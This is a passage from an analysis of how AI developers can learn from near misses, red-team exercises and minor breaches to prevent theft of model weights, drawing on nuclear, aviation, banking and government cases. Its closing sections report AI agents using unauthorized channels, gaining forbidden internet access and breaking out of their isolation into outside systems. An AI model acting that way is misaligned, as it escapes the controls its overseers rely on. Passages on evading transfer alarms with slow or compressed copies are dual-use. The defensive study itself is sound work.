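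Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that had designed the reactor, saw how much worse the same error could be at full power. They wrote internal memos urging the company to send its customers clearer instructions about when to leave the emergency supply on. The memos circulated for more than a year, and in that time the company did not send those instructions.

On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its operators also misread the water level and cut back the emergency supply. This time the reactor was running at nearly full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

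The presidential commission on the accident criticized the failure to pass on such lessons. At the end of 1979, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO analyses events at individual plants and sends recommendations to the others. It also sends inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to check how well each plant is run and whether it has acted on those recommendations. The aviation system has no equivalent of these inspections. The table compares the two systems.

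| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | NASA removes names and publishes the accounts | INPO gives inspection results to the plant's owner and keeps them from the public |
| Protection from penalties | Limited immunity for accidental violations | None from the regulator |
| Who analyses events | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | An industry body separate from any one operator |
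| Whether others act on the lesson | Nobody checks systematically | Peer inspectors check |
| Pressure to improve | Alerts that carry no penalty | Other operators' opinion, and insurance premiums linked to inspection results |

Operators had a strong reason to accept inspection, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the regulator against all of them. AI developers may share some of that interest. US nuclear plants did run more reliably in the following decades, but the government also tightened its rules, so we can't credit INPO with all of the improvement. Peer inspection also didn't catch everything. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

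### When the hazard also learns

The mountain that United's crew narrowly missed near Dulles was a fixed hazard, but a thief who fails may come back with a different method. If an alarm stops someone from copying two terabytes in half an hour, the thief has learned that the developer watches for large transfers and can try a slower one. A month without further alarms may mean that the thief has given up, or that the alarm can't detect the new attempt.

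Luck is also less likely to protect a developer when attackers can try repeatedly. If a defence stops 80% of attempts, a thief who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting past it at least once. A developer should therefore repair the weakness that a near miss exposes before treating the event as over.

Publishing a detailed report could help the next attacker by revealing which alarm worked and what it looks for. But staying silent leaves other developers uninformed, while the intruder already knows how the attempt failed. One compromise is to tell peers promptly which route the attacker used and which control failed, restrict the details of how defenders noticed, and publish a fuller account once the repairs are finished. Full publication suits mistakes better than attacks. For example, a developer could publish an account of the mistyped destination almost at once, because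 no attacker was involved and the repair is simple.

Confidentiality and independent analysis should transfer well to security. Immunity needs more care, because an employee who reports excessive access to the weights might have been misusing it. The aviation rules protect honest mistakes but not deliberate ones, and a developer could similarly promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports their own error, provided that an investigation finds no sign of theft. Peer inspection is the hardest part to copy, because inspectors from a rival would see valuable secrets. An independent team bound by confidentiality might be more acceptable.

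The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law adopted in 2022, defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but was prevented or did not happen. The definition covers threats to the confidentiality of stored data, so a blocked transfer of weights would qualify. Organizations can voluntarily report near misses to their national incident response team or another responsible authority, even if the directive's duties do not apply to them. Reporting cannot create new obligations for them, although the police may still investigate a crime. The authorities may deal with compulsory reports first.

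NIS2's definition of a near miss is much broader than the one in the experiments. Tinsley and colleagues studied only good outcomes that depended on chance, and they excluded last-minute heroic rescues. Under NIS2, a malicious email stopped by a spam filter arguably counts as a near miss. If a company reported every such email, the few events that came close to causing serious harm would be hard to find among the reports.

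There is little public evidence that companies use NIS2's provision for reporting near misses. National authorities must send the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, anonymized summaries every three months that include any near misses reported to them. However, there appears to be no published count of near misses alone, and no public example of a company that changed its defences because of one. Heavy use would be surprising, because NIS2 offers neither the personal immunity that encourages pilots to report nor inspectors who check whether anyone acted on a lesson.

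### Recording near misses around model weights

A developer can start its own record without waiting for an outside body. It could include events like those below, each of which could be useful even if nobody intended to steal anything.

| Near miss | What prevented harm | What the developer should find out |
|---|---|---|
| A control blocks a bulk transfer of weights | A rule on outgoing traffic | Would the rule also stop a slower transfer, or one from another site? |
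| A review finds that an employee could download whole models without needing to | The employee did not use the access | How long did the access exist, and can the logs rule out misuse? |
| Staff find a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected server | Nobody with bad intentions found it first | Who could have reached it, and why was it missing from the inventory? |
| An engineer publishes a storage password and cancels it minutes later | A quick reaction | What could the password open, and did anyone try it? |
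| An employee reports an offer of money for access | The employee's honesty | Whom else might the same person have approached? |

If the logs show that someone misused the access or the password, the developer should treat the event as a breach. If the logs are missing, calling it a near miss is only a guess.

A useful threshold is to record an event only if one more failure would have exposed a complete copy of the weights or the means to take one. That would include the mistyped destination, leave out ordinary spam, and keep the list short enough for people to read.

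The usual report on the mistyped destination would briefly state that a control blocked an unauthorized transfer, that the company lost no data, and that the system worked as designed. Those statements would be true, but they would make readers likely to see the incident as a disaster that did not happen.

A better report would begin with the loss that almost occurred. In this example, the developer keeps two-terabyte models at three sites, and the job could copy one gigabyte per second. The report could read as follows:

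- **What almost happened:** A complete copy of the leading model would have reached public storage in about 33 minutes. Anyone could then have downloaded it, and the company could not have recalled it.
- **What stopped it:** One rule on outgoing traffic blocked the connection. Nobody had to approve the transfer, and no other control would have stopped it.
- **What depended on luck:** Only one of the three sites has the rule. The scheduling software chose that site because it had spare capacity that night.
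- **What remains unknown:** The other two sites keep no record of destinations, so earlier transfers from them may have gone to the wrong place.
- **What will change:** The infrastructure team will install the rule at the other sites within a week. Transfers of whole models will then need a second person's approval.
- **How the company will check:** A tester from another team will try to send a decoy file of the same size from each site, first at full speed and then slowly.

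The third entry changes the meaning of the event most. If the software had been equally likely to choose any site, there would have been a two-in-three chance of the weights leaving the company. The report should include this estimate only because someone can verify which sites have the rule and how the software chooses between them. Readers would soon discount these reports if they described invented catastrophes.

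The fourth entry could be the most valuable. The engineer's mistake was harmless because it happened at the only site that could block the transfer. At either of the other two, it would have left no trace. A developer reassured by the blocked transfer would have no reason to check those sites.

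## Can a red-team exercise stand in for a breach?

A developer cannot choose when a near miss happens or what it reveals, but it can hire people to attack its systems. A good red-team exercise can prove that a route to the weights exists and show whether anyone notices an intruder using it, which is much of what the developer would learn from a breach. If the testers fail, the exercise is weaker evidence, because they may have missed something a real thief would find.

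### An exercise aimed at the weights

To plan a red-team exercise, a developer first chooses which attacker to imitate. For example, to test whether a criminal group of the kind that SL3 should stop could steal its leading model, it would study how such groups have broken into similar companies and pick a realistic starting point, such as a contractor's stolen password. To imitate a dishonest employee, it could instead give the testers an ordinary research account.

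The testers also need a goal clear enough that no one can dispute whether they reached it. If the goal were the obvious one, copying the weights to an outside server, a successful test would create the stray copy that the developer wants to avoid.

Testers can try to steal a marker file instead of the real weights, much like the decoy file suggested earlier for testing alarms. The developer fills the two-terabyte file with random numbers in the same format as the leading model and stores it next to the real weights with the same permissions, encryption and alarms. The testers succeed if they get the marker out to a server that the developer controls. The rules forbid them to open the real weights, and anyone who intercepted the marker would get only random numbers.

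The marker should be exactly as hard to steal as the weights. For example, if an alarm recognizes the real weights by name, the developer must add the marker's name to the alarm's list. A second marker, a quarter of the size, is also worth including, because a thief can shrink the weights that much by storing each number with 4 bits instead of 16, at some loss of quality. An alarm that reacts to two terabytes might miss half a terabyte. Neither file tests whether someone could read weights from the memory of the machines that answer customers' questions. For that, the developer could load the marker onto a spare machine with the same set-up.

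A small control group knows about the exercise in advance, but the defenders do not. The control group can stop the test at any time and check whether an alarm came from the testers or a real intruder. It also enforces the written rules, which usually forbid testers from disrupting services for customers or attacking companies that have not agreed to take part.

In an invented example, the testers log in on day 1 with the contractor's password. By day 9 they have found an access key in a shared notebook, and by day 16 they have used it to reach the storage that holds the marker. They copy it at 10 megabytes per second to avoid attention, which takes about 56 hours. An alarm goes off after five hours, but the analyst on duty mistakes the transfer for a routine backup. A colleague looks again 60 hours after the copying began and cuts the connection, about four hours after the copying finished.

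In the joint review, the testers and defenders compare their records. They find three things to fix: someone left a key in a notebook, the storage accepted that key, and the analyst could not tell a backup from a theft. The retest should change the details, since testers who look for the same key in the same notebook will check only the first repair. It should also measure how long the defenders take to cut the connection. If they now do so after 20 hours, they have stopped the theft of a complete copy, even though the testers got in again.

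A penetration test would probably have found the key or the permissive storage if the developer had asked for a test of those systems. It would not have exposed the analyst's mistake, because such tests seldom measure how defenders react. A test can also underrate a weakness that is serious only when combined with another. A tester who examined only the notebook might have reported a minor lapse without learning that the key opened the storage.

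### Five months inside a US agency

An exercise that CISA ran against a large US civilian agency in 2023 shows how long skilled testers can go unnoticed. The testers imitated a hostile state and gave the defenders no warning. They got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months, and separately through a phishing email. On an open file share, they found a former employee's list of passwords for powerful accounts, and at least two of the passwords had not changed in over eight years. They eventually took control of the agency's whole Windows network and crossed from there into a partner organization's systems.

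After five months the agency's security centre still did not appear to be investigating, so the testers told it what they had done. By then the centre had missed several chances to detect the intrusion. Security software had quarantined some of the testers' tools, including the original phishing program, but staff did not always review the alerts. System administrators had spent weeks looking into strange network traffic without telling the security centre. The testers watched the administrators investigate and moved their tools elsewhere.

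One of these missed chances is particularly relevant to weights. A bug in one of the testers' programs caused 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. Assuming the afternoon lasted six hours, continuous traffic at that rate would move a two-terabyte model in about two months.

After reaching their first goals, the testers made themselves more conspicuous, using a wider and often cruder range of methods to see what would attract attention. They then worked with the defenders for three months but withheld the addresses and file names they had used, so the defenders had to learn to recognize an intruder's behaviour instead of searching for a list of indicators. CISA reported that the defenders responded faster to known methods and uncovered some they had previously missed.

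| What helped the testers | What the agency did about it |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary service accounts with old or weak passwords | Removed over 30% of these accounts and changed more than 85% of the passwords |
| Servers that could connect freely to the internet | Introduced ways to detect and prevent unusual outgoing connections |
| Badly configured servers | Shut down whole clusters and rebuilt them from scratch |
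| Accounts outside the system that manages logins | Was still looking into improvements |

These changes are substantial for an attack in which the agency lost no data. But CISA's account does not describe a second unannounced attack, so it is unclear whether the agency would catch the next intruder sooner.

The agency was also slow to act on one of the exercise's first findings. The testers promptly told their contacts there about the unpatched web server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch and did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers. About two weeks after the testers got in, someone published code that made the same attack easy to repeat.

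### How regulators test banks

Bank regulators have made such exercises routine. Britain's programme, CBEST, began in 2014. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021) describes it as "intelligence-led penetration testing", though it is much broader than an ordinary penetration test. Outside specialists work out who would plausibly attack a particular bank and how, and accredited testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) explains that the exercises also assess how well the bank detects and responds to attacks.

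The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018, and national authorities could choose whether to adopt it. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required threat-led tests at the financial firms that authorities select as important and mature enough. These firms must normally test their live systems at least every three years, and the largest banks must use outside testers. Under the detailed rules, the attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and testers and defenders then work through the results together. The European Central Bank updated TIBER-EU in 2025 so that firms could use it to meet DORA's requirements.

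The latest British review, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), summarizes 13 assessments of banks, insurers and other financial firms. Most of the weaknesses were basic:

- Firms had unpatched or inconsistently configured systems.
- Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, and many accounts had more access than they needed.
- Monitoring was too poorly tuned to catch attacks early or notice data leaving.
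- Some firms did not properly separate the systems where they develop software from the ones that run the business.
- Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

The review counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Yet the firms rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers above their targets in every area. A firm can apparently know a lot about its attackers and still leave passwords in places they will search. Both results can be right, because the ratings and the attacks measure different things.

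The previous year's review had also reported continued gaps in basic defences, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024*. The regulators publish the pooled findings so that other firms can look for the same weaknesses, but their testers keep finding them. This is better evidence about how well firms learn from other firms' tests than about whether banks act on their own results, because the regulators may test different firms each year. A developer that only reads about other companies' exercises may learn much less from them than from its own.

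### What a clean report is worth

Suppose there is an 80% chance that an attacker has some usable route to a developer's weights, and that a red team would find an existing route 60% of the time. Out of 100 such developers, 80 have a route, and red teams miss it at 32 of them. Red teams therefore report finding no route at 52 developers, the 32 where they missed one and the 20 that have none. After a clean report, the chance that a route exists is still about 62% (32 out of 52).

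If a second, independent team also finds nothing, it will have missed about 13 of those 32 routes, and the chance falls to 39%. In general, with a starting probability p and a chance m that each team misses an existing route, the probability after n independent clean reports is:

pmⁿ / (pmⁿ + 1 − p)

| Exercises so far, all clean | Chance that a usable route exists |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One | 62% |
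| Two by independent teams | 39% |
| Three by independent teams | 20% |
| Two by the same team, with a 20% chance of finding what it missed before | 56% |
| Two by the same team, repeating the same work | 62% |

The same team adds less because it may have missed the route for a reason that has not changed. It may not know the necessary technique, or it may always start with employees' laptops and never look at the machines that schedule training jobs. The exercise's scope can also hide a route. If the only route runs through a cloud provider that the rules put off limits, ten different teams could find nothing and the chance that this route exists would still be 80%.

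Defenders can also get used to one red team's methods. CISA found that the agency's staff were accustomed to catching in-house red teams that used particular methods, and the new testers avoided nearly all of their alarms. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between CBEST assessments, and regulators ask for an explanation when firms don't.

The 80% and 60% are illustrative, and the 60% is especially hard to know. A developer could roughly estimate it by sending two teams against the same systems and comparing their findings, as in the fish-counting method used earlier for indicators. If each team finds ten weaknesses and six match, there are about 17 in total, and each team found about 60% of them. That 60% is probably too high, because both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses. For one clean report to lower the chance that a route exists from 80% to 10%,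 the team would have to find existing routes about 97% of the time.

A clean report also goes out of date as the developer's systems and staff change, while a finding remains valid for longer. Once testers have copied the marker file, the developer knows that its defences failed and has a record of every step they took, which victims of real thefts often lack.

### What testers may not do

Testers have to finish within weeks or months, but an intelligence agency can wait years for an opportunity. Even CISA's unusually long exercise lasted only about eight months. A developer can partly make up for this by giving the testers a head start, such as access to an internal machine that a patient intruder would probably have reached eventually. This leaves more time for the later stages of the attack, but the exercise then doesn't test how hard the first stage would have been.

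Staff are harder to test. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the company's stronger security standard, lists coercing employees as a possible form of attack. No responsible tester would threaten an engineer's family or offer a real bribe. Testers can borrow an employee's access to see how much a corrupt employee could take, but they cannot learn whether anyone would accept a bribe or whether colleagues would notice and report it.

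Private testers also need permission from whoever owns the systems they test, whereas CISA can legally test US federal agencies without telling them first. CISA notes that companies and agencies rarely test the routes between organizations, because of network ownership, legal agreements and suppliers' secrecy. An AI developer that rents its chips has the same problem with its cloud provider. DORA allows financial firms that share a technology supplier to run a pooled test of it, and AI developers that use the same cloud could try something similar.

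Rules can also become so restrictive that the testers have no realistic chance. In *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years* (Sobczak, 2015), Herb Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, said that if the attackers win a military exercise too quickly, organizers often restart it with tighter limits on them so that everyone else can continue training. That may be reasonable for an exercise with other purposes, but readers of the final report may not realize how easily the attackers won the first time.

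The most avoidable limit of a red-team exercise is a failure to repair what the testers find. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it mobilized more than 250 people in a security sprint to find and fix flaws across the company. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says staff gathered existing findings into a shared list and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. That speed suggests that at least some of the issues were already known but had not been given priority. Later checks also found that some repairs engineers had approved were not running on the company's machines, so a developer that counts approved repairs as finished will overestimate its security.

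The sprint was not a red-team exercise, and OpenAI did not say how many of the flaws could have exposed weights. OpenAI's experience is still relevant because weaknesses found by testers go through the same queues as any others.

### What AI developers have disclosed

When AI companies talk about red-teaming, they usually mean trying to make a model produce harmful answers. Such tests can't establish whether someone could copy the model's weights. In one, OpenAI gave the UK's AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, along with models that lacked some of their usual guardrails. AISI's specialists then looked for prompts that could reliably defeat the protections against biological misuse. The goal of "World-class internal red-teaming" in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) also concerned misuse of its models.

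There is much less information about attacks on the companies' own systems. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced a partnership with the security firm SpecterOps, which carries out continuous simulated attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. Those systems could well include the machines that hold weights, but the announcement does not mention a test aimed at copying the weights or what the testers managed to reach.

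SpecterOps has another connection to OpenAI. In April 2026 SpecterOps (2026) said that OpenAI had chosen it for a programme that gives selected security organizations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Using these models could make its tests harder to withstand. But a tester that values its access to a client's models also has a reason to keep the client happy, so occasional tests by a firm with no such tie would be useful.

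Anthropic's 2025 account is more specific about weights. The company used red-team exercises to look for gaps in its controls, and it hires outside testers to look for weaknesses in the protection of its weights. It also said that outside audits of its early plans had led to important improvements. It did not say what the improvements were, how far any testers got or how long they went unnoticed. The standard excludes state hackers who specifically target the company and insiders with access to the systems that process weights, so even a perfect result would not cover the attackers most likely to carry out a decisive theft.

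Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes the company's response to the incidents in which its models had reached real systems. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company is having unreleased models try to break out of the software that isolates them, so it can fix the weaknesses they find. A thief might exploit the same weaknesses, but the exercise doesn't test whether people can break in. Anthropic is also reducing the number of human and automated accounts that can reach its weights. That should make theft harder, but the company presented it as part of its response to the incidents, so it is not evidence that a red-team exercise led to better protection.

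Outsiders learn from these OpenAI and Anthropic accounts that security tests take place, but not how they turned out. Developers could say more without helping thieves. CISA published a detailed account of its exercise without naming the agency it tested, and the Bank of England pools results from several firms. A developer could at least publish how many days its defenders took to notice the testers, whether they noticed before a marker file left the network, and what share of the serious findings it had fixed after 90 days.

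### A simulated loss that moved leaders

Finding a weakness does little good if leaders treat the exercise as a game. In one well-known case, the US military's Eligible Receiver exercise in June 1997, leaders took it seriously. A National Security Agency team played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba, using only publicly available equipment and tools. The scenario included attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines, but the team also broke into real Defense Department networks and seriously disrupted military command systems.

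Most participants had no warning. Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, quotes one of the team's officers as saying that the defenders were "on the run by the third day", although the attackers had used only about 30% of their capabilities. Sobczak reported that the agency responsible for the military's networks needed months to fully restore its systems. The exercise therefore did some real harm, which may have made its lesson harder to dismiss.

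In response, John Hamre, then deputy defense secretary, warned publicly that American infrastructure was "wide open to disruption". The Department of Defense appointed a chief information officer, and in December 1998 it created its first joint command for defending its networks, which reported directly to the deputy secretary and later became US Cyber Command. Slides in the department's *Eligible Receiver 97-1* also called for more red teams and checks that the solutions worked.

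But the new command took eighteen months to set up, and in February 1998, before it was ready, hackers broke into military computers. Investigators named the incident Solar Sunrise and eventually traced it to two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing concluded that the intrusion had confirmed the exercise's findings. Legal questions were still unresolved, and the military still had no effective warning system. Martelle credits the exercise with leading directly to the command, but officials had also seen a real intrusion by the time they created it, so nobody can be sure that the exercise alone would have been enough.

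Lin doubted that the alarm had lasted. He told Sobczak that a "flurry of activity" followed the exercise before other priorities, including two wars, took over. A developer might keep some of that attention from fading by scheduling the next exercise before the first one ends, so that managers know someone will soon check their repairs.

If an exercise does lead a company to spend money on security before a breach, that money seems to be well spent, according to two studies cited by Hajizada and colleagues. Gandal and colleagues (2023) found that companies that had adopted security products before an incident were significantly less likely to suffer a data breach. Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that proactive investment prevented more breaches and was more cost-effective than reactive investment. Neither study concerns red-team exercises or thefts of weights, and Gandal is one of Hajizada's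 co-authors, who describe his earlier work as robust. Still, both studies are evidence that a company can spend effectively on security before it has been breached.

Kwon and Johnson, who studied healthcare organizations, also found that voluntary investments did more good than those made under outside pressure. The same could be true if a government made AI developers copy the banks' exercises. A developer that runs exercises only because the law requires them could choose a weak attacker and a narrow scope, then report that it found no problems. CBEST makes this harder by having outside specialists identify the attackers and requiring the scenarios to be severe as well as plausible.

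## Would a minor breach prompt investment before a decisive theft?

A minor breach could lead a developer to spend enough on security in time to prevent a decisive theft, even if its exercises had not. But this depends on several steps succeeding in sequence. The developer's response seems to be the least reliable step, since few firms spend more on security after a breach that cost them little.

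### What has to go right

A minor breach prevents a decisive theft only if all of these happen:

- The minor breach comes before the theft.
- The developer notices it.
- Managers understand that the weights were at risk, even if the attacker took nothing important.
- They pay for controls that would stop the theft, which may not be the controls that just failed.
- Staff finish installing the controls before a thief arrives.

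A simple model of these conditions uses four quantities:

- m is the number of minor breaches per year.
- d is the chance that the developer notices each one.
- t is the number of decisive thefts per year to expect if the developer changes nothing.
- L is the time in years that it takes to install the controls.

The developer notices md minor breaches a year on average. If noticed breaches and thefts happen independently and at steady rates, the chance that a noticed breach comes first is md / (md + t). The developer then needs L years without a theft, which has a chance of e^(−tL). The chance of a timely warning is therefore:

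md / (md + t) × e^(−tL)

Suppose a developer suffers a minor breach every two years on average (m = 0.5), notices 40% of these breaches (d = 0.4), faces a 10% yearly rate of theft (t = 0.1) and needs a year to install its controls (L = 1). A noticed breach comes before a theft 67% of the time, and the developer then has a 90% chance of getting through the year of installation without a theft. The chance of a warning early enough to install the controls is therefore about 60%. If managers draw the right conclusion and fund the right controls only 30% of the time, the chance that the breach leads to protection in time falls to 18%.

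These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI developers. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | Timely warning | Timely warning and adequate response |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 18% |
| The developer notices 80% of minor breaches | 72% | 22% |
| The developer notices 10% of minor breaches | 30% | 9% |
| Installation takes three months | 65% | 20% |
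| Installation takes three years | 49% | 15% |
| The yearly rate of theft is 2% | 89% | 27% |

The last row uses the 2% from the earlier estimate of a developer's risk. If thefts are that rare, a warning will almost certainly come first, so the developer's protection depends almost entirely on how it responds to that warning.

The right-hand column is slightly too pessimistic because it allows for only one chance to respond. If managers had a separate 30% chance of responding well to each breach they noticed, the figure for the starting case would be 34%. But managers who dismiss one breach will probably dismiss the next for the same reasons, so the true figure should be between 18% and 34%.

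The result changes much more if the minor breach is the first stage of the theft. In the model the two are unrelated, but an intruder who has got into a developer's email may be looking for a way to the weights. Suppose such an intruder needs three months on average and has the same chance of succeeding each day until they do. The chance that the weights are still safe is then about 93% a week after the break-in and about 2% (e^(−4)) after a year.

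A year-long security project is almost useless against that intruder. If the developer has a 40% chance of noticing the break-in at once, expelling the intruder within a week would save the weights about 37% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the project. The developer therefore has to treat any minor breach as the possible first stage of a theft until it can show otherwise, and remove the intruder before making other security improvements.

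### How firms respond to their most disruptive breach

*Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance* (Shaikh and Siponen, 2023) offers some evidence on how often firms respond to a breach by spending more. It analysed the answers of 722 firms to a UK government telephone survey carried out in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Each firm described its most disruptive breach or attack of the previous twelve months, placed the cost in one of twelve bands, from under £100 to £5 million or more, and said what it had done since to prevent another. Shaikh and Siponen checked whether those answers included increased spending on cybersecurity.

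Only 4.2% of the firms, or about 30, gave that answer. The others could still have responded to the breach without a larger budget, by training staff, changing settings or updating software. The survey also didn't follow firms over time, so it would have missed any later budget increase.

Firms were more likely to increase their spending after costlier breaches, with the odds rising by about 27% for each step up the cost scale. The average breach fell just below the band for £1,000 to £5,000. If 4.2% of firms in that band increased their spending, the estimate implies that only about 13% would do so after losses a hundred times as large (£100,000 to £500,000).

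That extrapolation is rough because only about 30 firms had increased their spending, and the separate estimates for cost, size, online presence, type of breach, industry and year all depended on them. The calculation also covers only 496 of the 722 responses, because Shaikh and Siponen's software dropped three groups of industries and one type of breach in which no firm had increased its spending.

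Shaikh and Siponen also tested whether it mattered who found the breach. They reasoned that a firm that hears of a breach from its bank or customers has reason to doubt its own monitoring. They estimated that each step up the cost scale raised the odds of more spending by about 69% when an outsider found the breach, but by only 12% when the firm found it.

The evidence for that difference is weak. The published p-value of 0.044 matches a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. The standard two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the basic link between cost and spending is stronger, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.02.

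An AI developer has far more money and far more to lose than most of these firms, some of which had fewer than ten employees. Journalists and legislators are also watching it. For these reasons, it should be more likely to respond to a breach. However, a minor breach may cost a developer very little. If an intruder spent a week close to the weights and left without them, the developer might pay only for the investigation. Managers who judge breaches by their cost would then underrate one that came close to a decisive theft.

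Other research found larger responses. *Cybersecurity Hiring in Response to Data Breaches* (2021) compared breach records with job advertisements and found that breached firms sought significantly more cybersecurity staff in the following quarters. They also sought more public relations staff, and did so sooner. The ransomware victims that Hajizada and colleagues studied also extended their core defences. Those victims had disclosed their attacks publicly, whereas the UK survey collected firms' confidential accounts of mostly small losses.

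Firms therefore probably respond to breaches that are expensive or embarrassing and leave most others to their technical staff. The model's 30% chance of an adequate response is a guess between these two cases. A minor breach would lead to timely protection only 2% of the time if that chance were 4%, and 48% of the time if it were 80%.

### Google and the US personnel office

Google is the most encouraging example of a company that changed after a serious intrusion. It detected the Aurora attack in December 2009 and announced in January 2010 that the attackers had stolen some of its intellectual property. In April, The New York Times reported that the attackers had taken source code for the system that controlled users' passwords. Besides changing its identity system as described earlier, Google rebuilt how its employees reach internal systems. Being on the office network was no longer enough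 by itself to get access, and each request had to come from a known person on a known device. Google called the new design BeyondCorp and published its first full account of it in December 2014.

Google could spend years on its response because its main assets were still worth protecting. It could change the system that the stolen code described, which would make the attackers' copy steadily less useful. A developer cannot make a stolen model less useful in this way. Google also had exceptional engineers and funding, and its case is famous partly because it responded so well, so it is a poor guide to what a typical victim does.

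The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, had much less time. Its inspector general had warned of serious weaknesses since at least 2005. In March 2014, according to SecurityWeek, the government's computer emergency team told OPM that an outside party had seen hackers taking data from OPM's network. The hackers had mainly taken descriptions of the network and its administrators' files. The Register (2016) described this as the first stage of a serious attack, because such files show an intruder where to go next.

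OPM then watched the intruder for about two months. It decided to act after the intruder installed keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' computers, according to a congressional report recounted by Krebs on Security (2016). On 27 May OPM shut down servers and cleaned the infected machines in an operation it called the "Big Bang".

A second intruder had entered on 7 May using a contractor's login, and OPM did not notice. Over the following months this intruder took background investigation files, personnel records and fingerprints, CBS News reported. OPM discovered the theft only in April 2015. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) reports the theft of 4.2 million personnel records and the background investigations of 21.5 million people. The investigation files can cover a person's debts, relatives and foreign contacts, and people cannot change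 their pasts, so the loss was about as permanent as a theft of weights.

OPM met most of the conditions at least partly. The smaller breach came first, an outsider noticed it, and officials understood that the background files were in danger. They also found money to respond, and in June 2014 OPM awarded a contract to improve its computer infrastructure. But the second intruder was already inside by then, and the improvements came too late.

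Jason Chaffetz, the Republican who chaired the committee, believed the two intruders were connected. According to Dark Reading's *OPM breach two waves of attacks likely connected congressional probe concludes*, he said OPM could have prevented the later theft by properly securing its data in March 2014. The report came from the committee's Republican majority and criticized an agency under a Democratic president, so its verdict on who was to blame deserves some caution, though the dates are less open to dispute.

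If the intruders in OPM's two breaches were connected, the minor breach made the larger theft more likely as well as being a warning of it. A developer should therefore be alarmed if someone steals diagrams of its storage systems or lists of the staff who run them, even though neither contains any weights.

OPM's two months of observation also involved a trade-off. Expelling an intruder immediately may leave other ways the intruder can get in undiscovered, but continuing to watch gives the intruder more time. OPM learned about the intruder it was watching but not about a second intruder. A developer could cut the connections between the affected systems and the weights on the first day, then continue to observe the intruder elsewhere.

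### What the incidents of 2026 paid for

The AI incidents of summer 2026 are a closer comparison. OpenAI received a smaller warning before its models broke into Hugging Face, and its first response was too narrow. In late May, an internal team saw an AI agent using an unauthorized message board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after agents brought down a shared software service by overloading it, the security team blocked one of the agents' routes, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service.

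According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that agents had been using the service to exchange messages. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet. Researchers who study organizational learning call fixing the immediate fault "single-loop" learning. In "double-loop" learning, the organization also questions the arrangements that allowed the fault.

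OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in was much broader. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI first stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company held back a larger run until 28 August.

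One lasting expense is the additional computing power for OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which the company estimates at about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI accepted this expense and the delays even though it had not lost any weights, which is evidence that a developer can respond strongly to a limited incident.

OpenAI also had a reason to act besides the incident. During the same weeks, it found signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have dangerous hacking abilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it would have done in response to either one alone.

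The new controls also didn't prevent another escape in September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October. In August, the company had said that it was only starting to introduce some of its new requirements. The September error may therefore have been in a system that it had not yet changed, which would make this another sound response that needed more time.

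Anthropic began its largest effort in early April and says that most of the work took place before July. The July incidents therefore did not prompt the effort, although the company described it in a post about them. Anthropic's security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

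Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused development of most new features. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic did not say how many of the 150 worked on security alone.

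Here a developer invested heavily without waiting for a breach. But the effort missed the outside tests in which Anthropic's models were already reaching real systems, and the company found those cases only after OpenAI's disclosure. A follow-up letter from the office of Texas congressman Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught these cases. Forecasts lead a company to protect what its staff already worry about, but an incident can expose something they had overlooked.

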